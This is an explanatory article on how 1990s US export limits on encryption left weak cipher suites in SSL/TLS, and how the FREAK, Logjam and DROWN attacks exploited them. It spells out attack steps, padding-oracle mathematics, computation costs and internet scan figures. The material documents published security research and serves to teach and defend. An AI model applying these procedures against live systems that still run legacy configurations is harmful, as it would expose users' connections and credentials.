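# FREAK, Logjam and DROWN: how 1990s export-grade cryptography weakened the web two decades later

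## What export-grade encryption was and how it entered the web

Export-grade cryptography is encryption that American software companies deliberately kept weak in the 1990s so they could sell their products abroad. The US government classed strong encryption with weapons and required a licence to export it, but quickly approved products with short keys. Browser and server makers therefore built both strong and weak options into SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), the protocol that secures web connections, which later became TLS (Transport Layer Security). The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. The weak options stayed in much of the world's software, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used them to break connections between up-to-date browsers and servers.

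### Keys and the cost of breaking them

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In symmetric ciphers such as RC4, which encrypted much of the early secure web, both sides hold the same key. An attacker who knows the algorithm can always try every key in turn, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the time this takes. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine testing a million keys a second would get through the 40-bit keys in under 13 days but would need about 10^25 years for the 128-bit ones.

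A browser and a server that have never been in contact need to share the same key over a network where others can listen. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, solves this problem. The early encrypted web relied on two public-key methods.

In RSA, the server picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. Anyone can encrypt a message m by computing m^e mod n, the remainder after dividing m^e by n. The server decrypts with a private number d, chosen so that d × e leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and the server can use e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 4^3 mod 33 = 31, and the server recovers it by computing 31^7 mod 33 = 4. Anyone who can factor n into p and q can work out d and decrypt every message encrypted with that key.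 The server can also use d to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with e.

In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the two sides publicly agree on a large prime p and a base g. The browser picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p. The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at g^ab mod p. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secrets 6 and 15, they send each other 8 and 19 and both compute 2. An eavesdropper who sees only 8 and 19 has to recover one of the secrets, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. This is trivial with numbers this small but infeasible when p is large enough.

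Key lengths for these two methods are not comparable with those for symmetric encryption. Known ways of factoring n or finding discrete logarithms are far faster than trying every possibility, so a 512-bit RSA key is far weaker than a 512-bit symmetric key.

### The export rules

For most of the Cold War and some years after it, the US government controlled encryption under the Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods. Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council's 1996 study for Congress. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the applications and routinely denied them, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). American software firms made more than half their sales abroad. When Representative Mel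 Levine introduced a bill to lift export controls on all commercially available encryption programs, the NSA compromised, and on 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association.

Under this agreement, mass-market software qualified for quick approval if it encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, and used keys of no more than 40 bits. If the two sides used a public-key method to agree on a key, its modulus (the n of RSA or the p of Diffie-Hellman) could be at most 512 bits. The software also had to prevent users from altering either mechanism. Vendors proved that they had implemented the cipher correctly by encrypting test data that the State Department sent them. The department first published these conditions in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, in October 1992, and could change them without asking for public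 comment. The National Research Council committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

| Task | Method | Common full-strength key, late 1990s | Export-grade limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the data | RC2 or RC4 | 128 bits | 40 bits |
| Sending a secret to the server | RSA | 1,024 bits | 512 bits |
| Agreeing on a secret jointly | Diffie-Hellman | 1,024 bits | 512 bits |

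Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home. For export, the US government offered fast approval for weak products but refused general licences for strong ones, with exceptions for banks and the foreign offices of US companies. No law required weak encryption in web protocols, but vendors chose it because they wanted the foreign half of their market. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that many companies exported weaker versions of their products and others stayed out of foreign markets.

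The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because every foreign target that adopted it became harder to overhear. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council committee that they expected to lose the ability to eavesdrop in the long run, so the aim was to buy time. Licensing also made vendors explain their products to the government, which let officials watch and influence the market. In the White House memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), President Clinton also warned that international criminal organisations could use encryption to threaten the safety of Americans.

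Industry objected that the controls cost it sales without keeping encryption from anyone who wanted it. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Vendors also complained that they could not predict decisions because officials sometimes refused on classified grounds. The committee thought both sides were partly right. Determined governments already had unbreakable ciphers of their own, but very few foreign firms sold ordinary office software with built-in encryption, and the controls had slowed adoption in that larger market.

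Others objected that the encryption the government would allow to be exported was too weak. In the 1992 report *NSA allows encryption*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel quoted Dave Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility as saying that 40-bit keys would "promulgate a false sense of security". Eugene Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break the ciphers it had approved. The committee later noted that if people distrust any encryption the NSA approves, vendors and the agency can never agree on an acceptable level.

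### How the weak options entered the handshake

Netscape, the company behind the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed SSL while these rules were in force. It needed a protocol that would work between any browser and any server, whether or not the software had crossed the US border. The solution lay in the handshake, the opening messages in which the two sides choose their methods and agree on keys. In SSLv3 and in TLS up to version 1.2, it runs as follows:

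1. ClientHello: the browser sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms and key lengths, for example RSA key exchange with 128-bit RC4.
2. ServerHello: the server picks one suite from the list and sends a random number of its own.
3. Certificate: the server sends its public key in a document signed by a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to check who controls a website.
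4. Key exchange: with RSA, the browser makes up a secret and encrypts it under the server's public key. With Diffie-Hellman, the server sends p, g and g^b mod p under its signature, and the browser answers with g^a mod p.
5. Finished: both sides derive the keys for the session from the shared secret and the two random numbers. Each then sends a checksum, computed with the new secret, over all the handshake messages so far. If anyone has changed a message on the way, the checksums disagree and the connection ends.

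The first messages of a TLS handshake are unencrypted because the two sides have no keys yet. Only the Finished messages protect the choice of cipher suite from tampering, and an attacker who can find the shared secret quickly enough can forge them.

To satisfy the export rules, the protocol's designers added cipher suites with "EXPORT" in their names. A browser for the American market listed both 128-bit and 40-bit suites, while the export version listed only the 40-bit ones. An American server supported both and chose according to the visitor's browser. Netscape's domestic browser used 128-bit RC4 by default with a domestic server. If either the browser or the server was an export product, the connection used 40-bit encryption.

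An American server's certificate normally contained an RSA key longer than 512 bits, which an export browser could not use for key exchange. The export conditions limited RSA keys for key exchange to 512 bits but did not limit keys used for signatures. The server therefore generated a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed it with its long-term key and sent it after the certificate. The browser checked the strong signature and then encrypted its secret with the weak temporary key. Export suites with Diffie-Hellman worked in a similar way, with the server using its long-term key to sign a 512-bit prime.

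Under this arrangement, American servers and browsers had to support the weak suites too. A US shop that removed them from its server could not have made secure connections with customers who used export browsers, and an American browser without them could not have opened a secure connection to a site running exported server software.

Many Americans ended up with the weak version. Netscape sold its strong browser in boxes and offered the export-grade one as a download, because people abroad could download it too. The download was much more convenient, and the National Research Council found that it was far more widely deployed inside the United States than the boxed product. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic users could replace with some effort. Writing a second version of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much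 more, and the council's committee concluded that the controls pushed large vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" they could sell everywhere. Even the FBI, which favoured controls, told the committee that the controls might well have slowed sales of encryption within the country.

Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) reported that Lotus, an office-software company, had won approval to export software with 64-bit keys by agreeing to reveal 24 of the bits to the US government. The government then had only 40 bits to find, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which would take about 17 million times as long.

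### Breaking export-grade keys in the 1990s

The 40-bit limit was low even when the government set it. According to Garfinkel, a computer running 100 million instructions per second could break a 40-bit RC4 key in a year. Avadis Tevanian, director of system software at the computer maker NeXT, estimated that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke the export-grade encryption in Netscape's own protocol. Someone had published a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop, with a fictitious name and address, as a challenge. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, and found the key in eight days after trying a little more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also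 broke an export-grade key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. Neither had any special access, and Doligez remarked that many people could use as much computing power as he had.

Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took much more work than searching for a 40-bit key, but it exposed every session that relied on the server's key rather than just one. The best public estimate of the work involved came from *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, in which Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe how they factored RSA-129, a 129-digit (426-bit) number, in April 1994. The inventors of RSA had published the number as a challenge in 1977, when one of them estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines did the bulk of the work in under 220 days, mostly in spare computer time overnight and at weekends.

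The team estimated that its effort took 4,000 to 6,000 mips years, where one mips year is the work done in a year by a machine that executes a million instructions per second. The running time of their algorithm, the quadratic sieve, grows with the number n approximately as exp(√(log n · log log n)). Going from 129 digits to 512 bits multiplies the running time by about 92, so they expected a 512-bit number to take at least 500,000 mips years. They thought a real attacker would use a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, and buy perhaps 5,000 processors. On that basis, Atkins and colleagues concluded that 512-bit keys were vulnerable to any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. Governments and large companies could afford this, though individuals could not yet.

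They were right about the algorithm. In August 1999 a team led by Herman te Riele at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, used the number field sieve to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit challenge number. The main stage took about three and a half months on some 300 workstations and PCs. The whole computation took roughly 8,000 MIPS years, less than a fiftieth of the 1994 figure for the older method. Seven months earlier the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had published TLS 1.0, which still included the 512-bit export suites.

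### The relaxation of the rules, 1996 to 2000

According to Tech Monitor, the National Research Council had recommended that the government allow easy export of products with DES, a standard cipher with 56-bit keys, and raise the limit periodically as technology advanced. The government relaxed its limits more slowly, and at first asked for something in return.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. An executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), allowed officials to refuse a licence even where foreign companies already sold a comparable product, which had been industry's main argument for looser controls. The Commerce Department's new rule, published in the Federal Register (1996)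 on 30 December, kept the old limits of 40 and 512 bits for the fastest review, which now took seven working days. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, systems that let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. The administration had pursued the same aim since 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls.

Two years later the department dropped that condition. Its 31 December rule in the Federal Register (1998) let companies export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan. It also let them export products with keys of any length to certain users, including online merchants in approved countries who used SSL to take orders. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, public-key methods in the 56-bit products could use keys of up to 1,024 bits, double the old limit.

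The US lifted its general limits on the key length of exported encryption on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government user, and retail products to governments as well, after a technical review. Seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism remained excluded. A vendor whose weak product had already passed review could lengthen its keys by sending the bureau a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else. The rule did not require vendors to remove the old cipher suites, and much software with longer keys still offered the 40-bit and 512-bit options long after the limits had ended.

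## FREAK and Logjam: downgrading strong connections to 512-bit keys

In a downgrade attack, a man-in-the-middle (an attacker on the network path who can read, change and block messages) makes a browser and a server use weaker cryptography than they would otherwise have chosen. The attacker does this by changing the unencrypted opening messages of the handshake. If the browser offers only strong cipher suites, the attacker replaces its list with one containing only export suites. A server that still supports those suites picks one, because it cannot yet detect that the browser never offered it.

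The Finished messages should expose the change, because the two sides' checksums then cover different lists. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains that a browser that accepts only strong suites should therefore always get a strong connection, whatever else the server supports.

However, the key for these checksums comes from the same key exchange. An attacker who gets the browser to accept a 512-bit exchange, and can break it before the handshake ends, can therefore forge the checksum that the browser expects.

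FREAK got around three obstacles that, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green (2015) in *Attack of the week*, had led his field to stop worrying about export suites. By 2015 the main browsers no longer offered them, cryptographers thought hardly any servers supported them, and factoring a 512-bit key for every connection seemed too much work.

### FREAK

Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced FREAK ("factoring RSA export keys") in March 2015. The attack works as follows:

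1. The browser sends a ClientHello that offers ordinary RSA suites. The attacker replaces them with export RSA suites and passes the message on.
2. The server picks an export suite. The attacker edits the ServerHello so that it names an ordinary RSA suite, and forwards the server's certificate unchanged.
3. The server sends a temporary 512-bit RSA key, which it has signed with its long-term key. The attacker forwards this too.
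4. The browser should now break off, because a server never sends a temporary key in an ordinary RSA handshake. A browser with the FREAK bug instead checks the signature, which is genuine, and uses the 512-bit key in place of the long one in the certificate.
5. The browser encrypts its secret with the weak key. The attacker, who has factored that key, decrypts the secret, derives the session keys and forges the Finished message.

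From then on the attacker can read and change everything on the connection.

The bug in step 4 arose from the way programmers had combined the cipher suites. The TLS standards list the messages for each suite but leave programmers to write one program that handles them all. In a simplified example from Beurdouche and colleagues, one suite requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. To reuse code, a programmer writes a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. It handles both suites correctly but also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or checked.

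The team built a tool that reorders messages, omits some or inserts others from a different cipher suite, and used it to test which TLS libraries accepted the altered sequences. OpenSSL (used by Android's browser), Apple's SecureTransport (used by Safari) and Microsoft's library all accepted a temporary RSA key they had not requested. Most mobile and desktop browsers were vulnerable. They no longer offered export suites, but their libraries still contained the code for them.

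Factoring a 512-bit key takes hours, and a browser will not wait that long. But generating RSA keys was slow, so many servers reused them. By default, Apache's encryption module, mod_ssl, made one export key when the server started and kept it until the server restarted. An attacker could therefore connect as an ordinary visitor, request an export suite, and factor the server's key before intercepting anyone's connection. The server's signature also covered the random numbers from each handshake, so the attacker had to relay a freshly signed message to each victim, but that message still contained the key the attacker had already factored.

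A commenter on Green's post connected twice to each of 368 sites that supported export suites and got the same key both times from 231 of them. The other 137 may have made a new key for each connection, or may have had several machines behind one address.

University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of about 14 million sites with trusted certificates supported export RSA. (Green had first published a figure of 5.2%.) Most of the sites that supported it belonged to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for other organisations. They included the sites of the White House, the US tax authority and the NSA. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several of the export keys on computers rented from Amazon. Each key took about 7.5 hours and cost $104, and the team used one to show a false page to a visitor to the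 NSA's site. Heninger and her colleagues later cut this to four hours and $75 per key.

Atkins and colleagues estimated in 1994 that breaking a 512-bit key would cost a few million dollars. Heninger used the number field sieve, as te Riele's team had in 1999, but she had faster processors, free software and a cloud provider that rented machines by the hour. By October 2026, even the older quadratic sieve could factor a 512-bit number. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) describes using it on graphics processors to factor RSA-155, the same number te Riele's team had factored.

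The 36.7% figure counts servers, but to use FREAK an attacker also needed a victim with a vulnerable browser and a position on the network between the two, for example by running a Wi-Fi hotspot. Browser makers could fix the flaw with a patch, and OpenSSL had quietly released its own in January 2015.

### Logjam

Another commenter on Green's post wondered whether a similar attack would work on 512-bit Diffie-Hellman. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that it would. The attack, named Logjam, needed no bug in the browser.

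1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman suites. The attacker replaces the list with export Diffie-Hellman suites.
2. The server picks an export suite, and the attacker edits the ServerHello to name the ordinary equivalent.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime p, the base g and its value g^b mod p, all under its signature. The attacker forwards the message untouched.
4. The browser checks the signature, finds it valid and answers with g^a mod p.
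5. The attacker computes b from g^b, uses it to find the shared secret, and completes the handshake with the browser in the server's name.

The fault is in the protocol, because the server's signature covers p, g, g^b and the two random numbers but not the cipher suite. The message has the same format in export and ordinary handshakes, so to the browser, the server appears only to have chosen a short prime, which the standard allowed. Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits. Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had pointed out a related weakness in SSLv3 in the 1990s. If the server had also signed the cipher suite, neither attack would have worked.

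Step 5 has to happen while the browser waits, and servers rarely reused b in export handshakes (only 0.1% did in the team's test). But the hard part of finding b depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance and use the result against every server that uses the same prime.

With p = 23 and g = 5, the attacker can simply list all the powers of 5 before anyone connects:

| Secret x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
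|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5^x mod 23** | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| **Secret x** | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| **5^x mod 23** | 18 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 1 |

If a browser and a server send each other 8 and 19, the attacker looks up 8 in the table, finds the secret 6 and computes their shared secret, 19^6 mod 23 = 2. If another pair send 10 and 18, the same table gives the secret 3, and their shared secret is 18^3 mod 23 = 13. The attacker makes the table once and can then break any exchange that uses this prime and base.

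A full table for a 512-bit prime would need about 10^154 entries, but the number field sieve needs only the logarithms of small primes. In the toy example, the attacker could store just the logarithms of 2, 3 and 5, which are 2, 16 and 1. Since 18 = 2 × 3 × 3, its logarithm is 2 + 16 + 16 = 34, which reduces to 12 because the powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps. The number 19 is not a product of the stored primes, but 19 × 5 = 95 leaves remainder 3 on division by 23, so the logarithm of 19 is 16 − 1 = 15. With real keys, the attacker spends nearly all of the computation on collecting the logarithms of the small primes, and can then break a particular target down into those primes quickly.

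Adrian and colleagues did this for three 512-bit primes. For each one, they spent about 15 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores searching for relations between small primes, then 120 hours on a smaller cluster solving the resulting system of equations, which had more than two million unknowns. Including some preparation, the whole job took a week, or about ten years on a single core. It produced a 2.5-gigabyte file of logarithms. With this file, one 36-core machine could break an individual key exchange in a median of 70 seconds, and the slowest took 206 seconds.

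The team had chosen its primes by scanning the web in March 2015. Among the million most popular domains, 539,000 used HTTPS (web pages over TLS), and 8.4% of those supported export Diffie-Hellman. Of the sites that did, 82% used the same prime, which had shipped with the Apache web server since 2005, and another 10% shared a second one from 1999. One week of computation was therefore enough to attack about 7% of popular HTTPS sites. Developers had copied standard primes because good ones are slow to generate, and sharing long primes seemed harmless. Mathematicians knew that a precomputation could be reused, but most of the people who built and ran servers did not.

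Seventy seconds is still a long time for a handshake. Command-line programs such as git often wait indefinitely, and the team could keep Firefox waiting by sending it warning messages that reset its timer, but other browsers gave up after about a minute. Several of these used a feature called False Start, which lets a browser send its first request before it receives the server's Finished message. An attacker could record that request, which often contained a password or login cookie, and decrypt it later. For most browsers, this was a greater practical danger than the takeover of a whole connection.

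The team found 118 popular domains that used primes of 512 bits or less in their ordinary cipher suites. Anyone who had done the precomputation could decrypt some connections to these sites just by listening, without forcing a downgrade. One of the domains was www.fbi.gov, and the team decrypted test connections it had made to that site.

Logjam affected fewer servers than FREAK but took much less computation per victim. An attacker using FREAK had to factor a new key for each server and again after each restart, while a Logjam precomputation for one prime stayed useful for as long as servers used that prime. In response, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome began moving to reject primes shorter than 1,024 bits.

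### Had the NSA done the same for 1,024-bit primes?

The same paper examined whether a government could do this precomputation for 1,024-bit primes, which were the normal full-strength choice rather than export-grade. The danger came from millions of servers sharing a few primes, and it would have existed even if the US had never restricted encryption.

Adrian and colleagues estimated the cost by scaling up from smaller computations:

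| Length of prime | Precomputation | Each connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits (measured) | 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits (estimated) | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
| 1,024 bits (estimated) | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

Forty-five million core-years is out of reach for ordinary computers, but a government could have chips made for the job. The team estimated that $8 million of chips could finish the search for relations in a year. Solving the equations would be harder. Doing it in a year on general-purpose supercomputers would cost about $11 billion, though special hardware might cut this by a factor of 80, to the hundreds of millions. The US budget for code-breaking and related work, which includes the NSA, was $10.5 billion in 2012, so the agency could have afforded the computation for one or a few such primes.

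The other half of the argument came from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked and *Der Spiegel* had published. They describe a system that passively eavesdrops on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect companies' offices and staff, and decrypts their traffic. The system records both halves of the VPN's opening handshake and sends them to high-performance computers, which return the session keys. It holds the encrypted traffic for up to 15 minutes while it waits. It also needs the password that the two ends of some VPNs share in advance. An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms would need exactly these inputs. Most VPNs the team scanned preferred the same 1,024-bit prime, which had been in the standards since 1998.

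The team scanned random samples of internet addresses to see what such a break would expose. An eavesdropper who had done the precomputation for that prime could read traffic to 66% of VPN servers and 26% of servers for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. The VPN figure excludes the many servers that refused to negotiate with the scanner. A precomputation for another 1,024-bit prime would have exposed connections to 18% of popular HTTPS sites without a downgrade.

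Adrian and colleagues did not claim to prove that the NSA had done this. The documents do not describe how the agency recovers the keys. Some mention malicious software on VPN devices, but they add that decryption then does not require the handshake, which suggests a separate method. The cost estimate is also rough because it relies on a formula for how the work grows for very large numbers, and on the hope that special hardware helps as much with discrete logarithms as with factoring.

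Each key requires solving a separate logarithm, which takes about 30 core-days, so meeting the NSA's target of 100,000 keys an hour would occupy about 72 million ordinary cores. The agency would have needed special chips for this step too, and the paper suggests that the chips for the first stage could do it. The hypothesis fits the documents better than the alternatives the team considered, such as a secret break of the ciphers themselves, but it remains an inference.

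### 1,024-bit keys since 2015

Public computations have moved closer to 1,024 bits. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) reports an experiment with factoring and discrete logarithms at 240 digits, or about 795 bits. In September 2026, two factoring records were broken within 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. For the second, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that factoring this 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

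A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, according to the formula that Adrian's team used. If Weis's software scaled that well, factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key would take roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large company could manage. The 2015 estimates suggest that the precomputation for discrete logarithms with a 1,024-bit prime takes about 40 times as much work as factoring an RSA key of the same length.

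In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents found them with guidance from human experts, including Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who co-wrote the Logjam paper.

A method from DeepMind extends precomputation to RSA. Each RSA key has its own modulus, so an attacker cannot prepare for one shared number as with Diffie-Hellman. But *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown in theory that much of the work of factoring can be reused for many keys of the same length. After preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, DeepMind's method would break each additional 1,024-bit key with about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier batch methods needed. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, notes that nobody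 has yet implemented the method and that the saving comes from a mathematical model.

DeepMind's other result concerns forged signatures. An attacker who can get a device to sign about four billion chosen values can afterwards forge a signature without learning the key. Another group had carried out this attack in September 2026 using 1,380 core-years. According to Antipov, DeepMind's agents repeated it against a simulated device using 391 core-years, whereas factoring the key would have taken at least 500,000. Many standards add fixed padding to a message before signing, which makes forgery harder, but the team found that padding gives no added protection once the attacker controls about half of the padded block. The attack does not work on devices that compute the hash (a short digest of the message) themselves.

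Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). In early December 2026, however, the NSA advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces both RSA and Diffie-Hellman. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the warning to findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published.

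## DROWN, and why the weak ciphers stayed for two decades

Researchers announced DROWN ("decrypting RSA with obsolete and weakened encryption") on 1 March 2016. It exploited 40-bit symmetric keys, whereas FREAK and Logjam broke 512-bit public keys. The victim's browser and server can use TLS 1.2 with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and the attacker does not have to change any of their messages, so DROWN is not a downgrade attack.

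The attacker records the connection and then contacts a server that holds the same RSA key and still supports SSLv2, which Netscape published in 1995. This may be the website's own server or a different one, such as the company's mail server. Its replies help the attacker decrypt the secret that the victim's browser sent. Updating the browser does not prevent the attack, because the browser never uses SSLv2.

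### Padding oracles

A 2,048-bit RSA key encrypts blocks of 256 bytes, but the secret a browser sends is much shorter, so the browser pads it. In SSL and older versions of TLS, the padded block consists of a byte with the value 0, a byte with the value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 0 byte and then the secret. The server decrypts the block, checks the format and takes everything after the second 0 byte as the secret.

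A padding oracle is a server whose responses reveal whether a ciphertext decrypts to a correctly formatted message. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker can decrypt an RSA message using only these yes-or-no answers. The attack works because multiplying a ciphertext by s^e multiplies the decrypted message by s. With the toy key n = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 31 by 2^3 gives 248, which leaves remainder 17 when divided by 33, and 17 decrypts to 8, twice the original message.

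The attacker tries many values of s and notes which ones the server accepts. Each acceptance shows that the multiplied message starts with the bytes 0 and 2. If the modulus n is k bytes long and B = 2^(8(k − 2)), then 2B ≤ ms − rn < 3B for some whole number r, so the message m lies between (2B + rn)/s and (3B + rn)/s. Further acceptances narrow the range until only one value of m remains.

Bleichenbacher's attack became known as the "million-message attack" after the number of queries it needed. Server developers responded by having the server continue with a random secret when the padding is wrong. In TLS the browser has to send its Finished message before the server sends its own. An attacker who does not know the secret cannot produce a valid Finished message, so the connection fails in the same way whether the padding was right or wrong.

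### How export ciphers turned SSLv2 into an oracle

In SSLv2, the browser chooses a master key, usually 16 bytes long, and sends it to the server. With a full-strength cipher, it encrypts the whole key with RSA. With a 40-bit export cipher, it sends 11 bytes in the clear and encrypts only the other five. The server combines the two parts, derives the session keys, then encrypts a random number the browser supplied earlier and sends it back. It does this before the browser has proved that it knows the master key.

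In *DROWN* (2016), Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues showed how to test a ciphertext against such a server:

1. The attacker sends the ciphertext with any 11 clear bytes and receives the encrypted reply.
2. The attacker tries all 2^40 possible values of the five secret bytes until one decrypts the reply to the right number.
3. The attacker connects again and sends the same ciphertext. If the padding was correct, the server recovers the same five bytes, and the value from step 2 also decrypts the second reply. If the padding was wrong, the server has made up new random bytes, and the value does not work.

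The countermeasure to Bleichenbacher's attack reveals whether the padding was correct here, because the made-up bytes change from one connection to the next. Step 2 would be infeasible with a 128-bit secret. With 40 bits, the team's software could try every key in about 36 minutes on one graphics card, testing 515 million keys a second. The attacker also learns five bytes of any correctly padded message, which reduces the number of queries.

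The attacker still has to overcome a mismatch in length, because the secret in a TLS handshake is 48 bytes long and an SSLv2 server using an export cipher accepts only five-byte secrets. To get around this, the attacker multiplies the hidden message by a fraction close to 1, such as 7/8. If the message is divisible by 8, the result is a whole number of similar size, so it often still starts with the bytes 0 and 2, but the later bytes change unpredictably. With this fraction, about one attempt in 7,774 produces a message with a 0 byte in the right place for a five-byte secret.

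The attacker therefore records about 1,000 connections and tries several fractions on each until the server accepts one. This takes about 20,000 connections to the SSLv2 server, since each query needs two. The attacker uses another 20,000 or so to recover the rest of the message, then reverses the multiplication to get the original TLS secret.

The whole attack needs about 2^50 trial decryptions, roughly as many as searching all the 40-bit keys a thousand times. It needs far fewer full searches than queries, partly because the attacker can predict the last bytes of later messages after finding the first valid one. The computation took under eight hours on 200 rented Amazon machines, at a cost of $440, and under 18 hours on 40 graphics cards in servers worth about $18,000.

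The attacker cannot choose which of the 1,000 connections to decrypt. But a user's browser sends the same login cookie repeatedly, so one connection may be enough to take over an account. The attack reveals that session's keys, not the server's private key. Recorded connections that used Diffie-Hellman are safe from this attack, because the browser never sent a secret encrypted with RSA.

### Exposure through shared keys

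Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet in January and February 2016 for servers that supported SSLv2, and then for others that used the same RSA keys:

| Servers | Supported SSLv2 | Vulnerable, including through shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| All HTTPS servers | 17% | 33% |
| HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates | 10% | 22% |
| HTTPS servers of the million most popular domains | 13% | 25% |
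| Mail servers on the standard port (25) | 28% | 50% |

Shared keys nearly doubled the number of vulnerable HTTPS servers, to 11.4 million. Organisations often put one key on several machines to make it easier to spread traffic among them. Some administrators also seem not to have understood what the key was for. After Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the OpenSSL library that could leak private keys, many administrators replaced their certificates but kept the same key.

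The problem extends beyond the web. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) examined the encrypted tunnels that phones use for Wi-Fi calls and found that at least 13 mobile operators, with 140 million customers, were apparently using the same set of private keys.

If each service had used its own key, a company's mail server could not have exposed its website to the attack described so far. But a second version of DROWN let an attacker impersonate a server during a live connection, and separate keys would not always have stopped that.

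### The one-minute variant

SSLv2's key message has a field for sending part of the master key unencrypted, which export ciphers needed. The field should be empty with a full-strength cipher, but from at least 1998 OpenSSL accepted unencrypted bytes with those ciphers too. It put them at the front of the master key and dropped the same number of bytes from the end of the encrypted part.

Suppose an attacker has recorded an SSLv2 connection with a 16-byte key. The attacker resends the encrypted key to the server with 15 unencrypted zero bytes. The server's master key is now 15 zeros followed by the first secret byte, which the attacker can find by trying up to 256 values. Sending 14 zeros on the next connection exposes the second byte, and so on. After 15 connections and about 1,920 trials on average, the attacker has the whole key.

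The same bug makes a much faster padding oracle. The attacker supplies enough clear bytes to fill the entire master key. The server uses those bytes if the padding is correct and random bytes if it is wrong, so the attacker can tell which from its reply without any search. This variant does not need export ciphers. The team ran it with triple DES, a full-strength cipher with a 24-byte key, because it reveals more of the message at a time.

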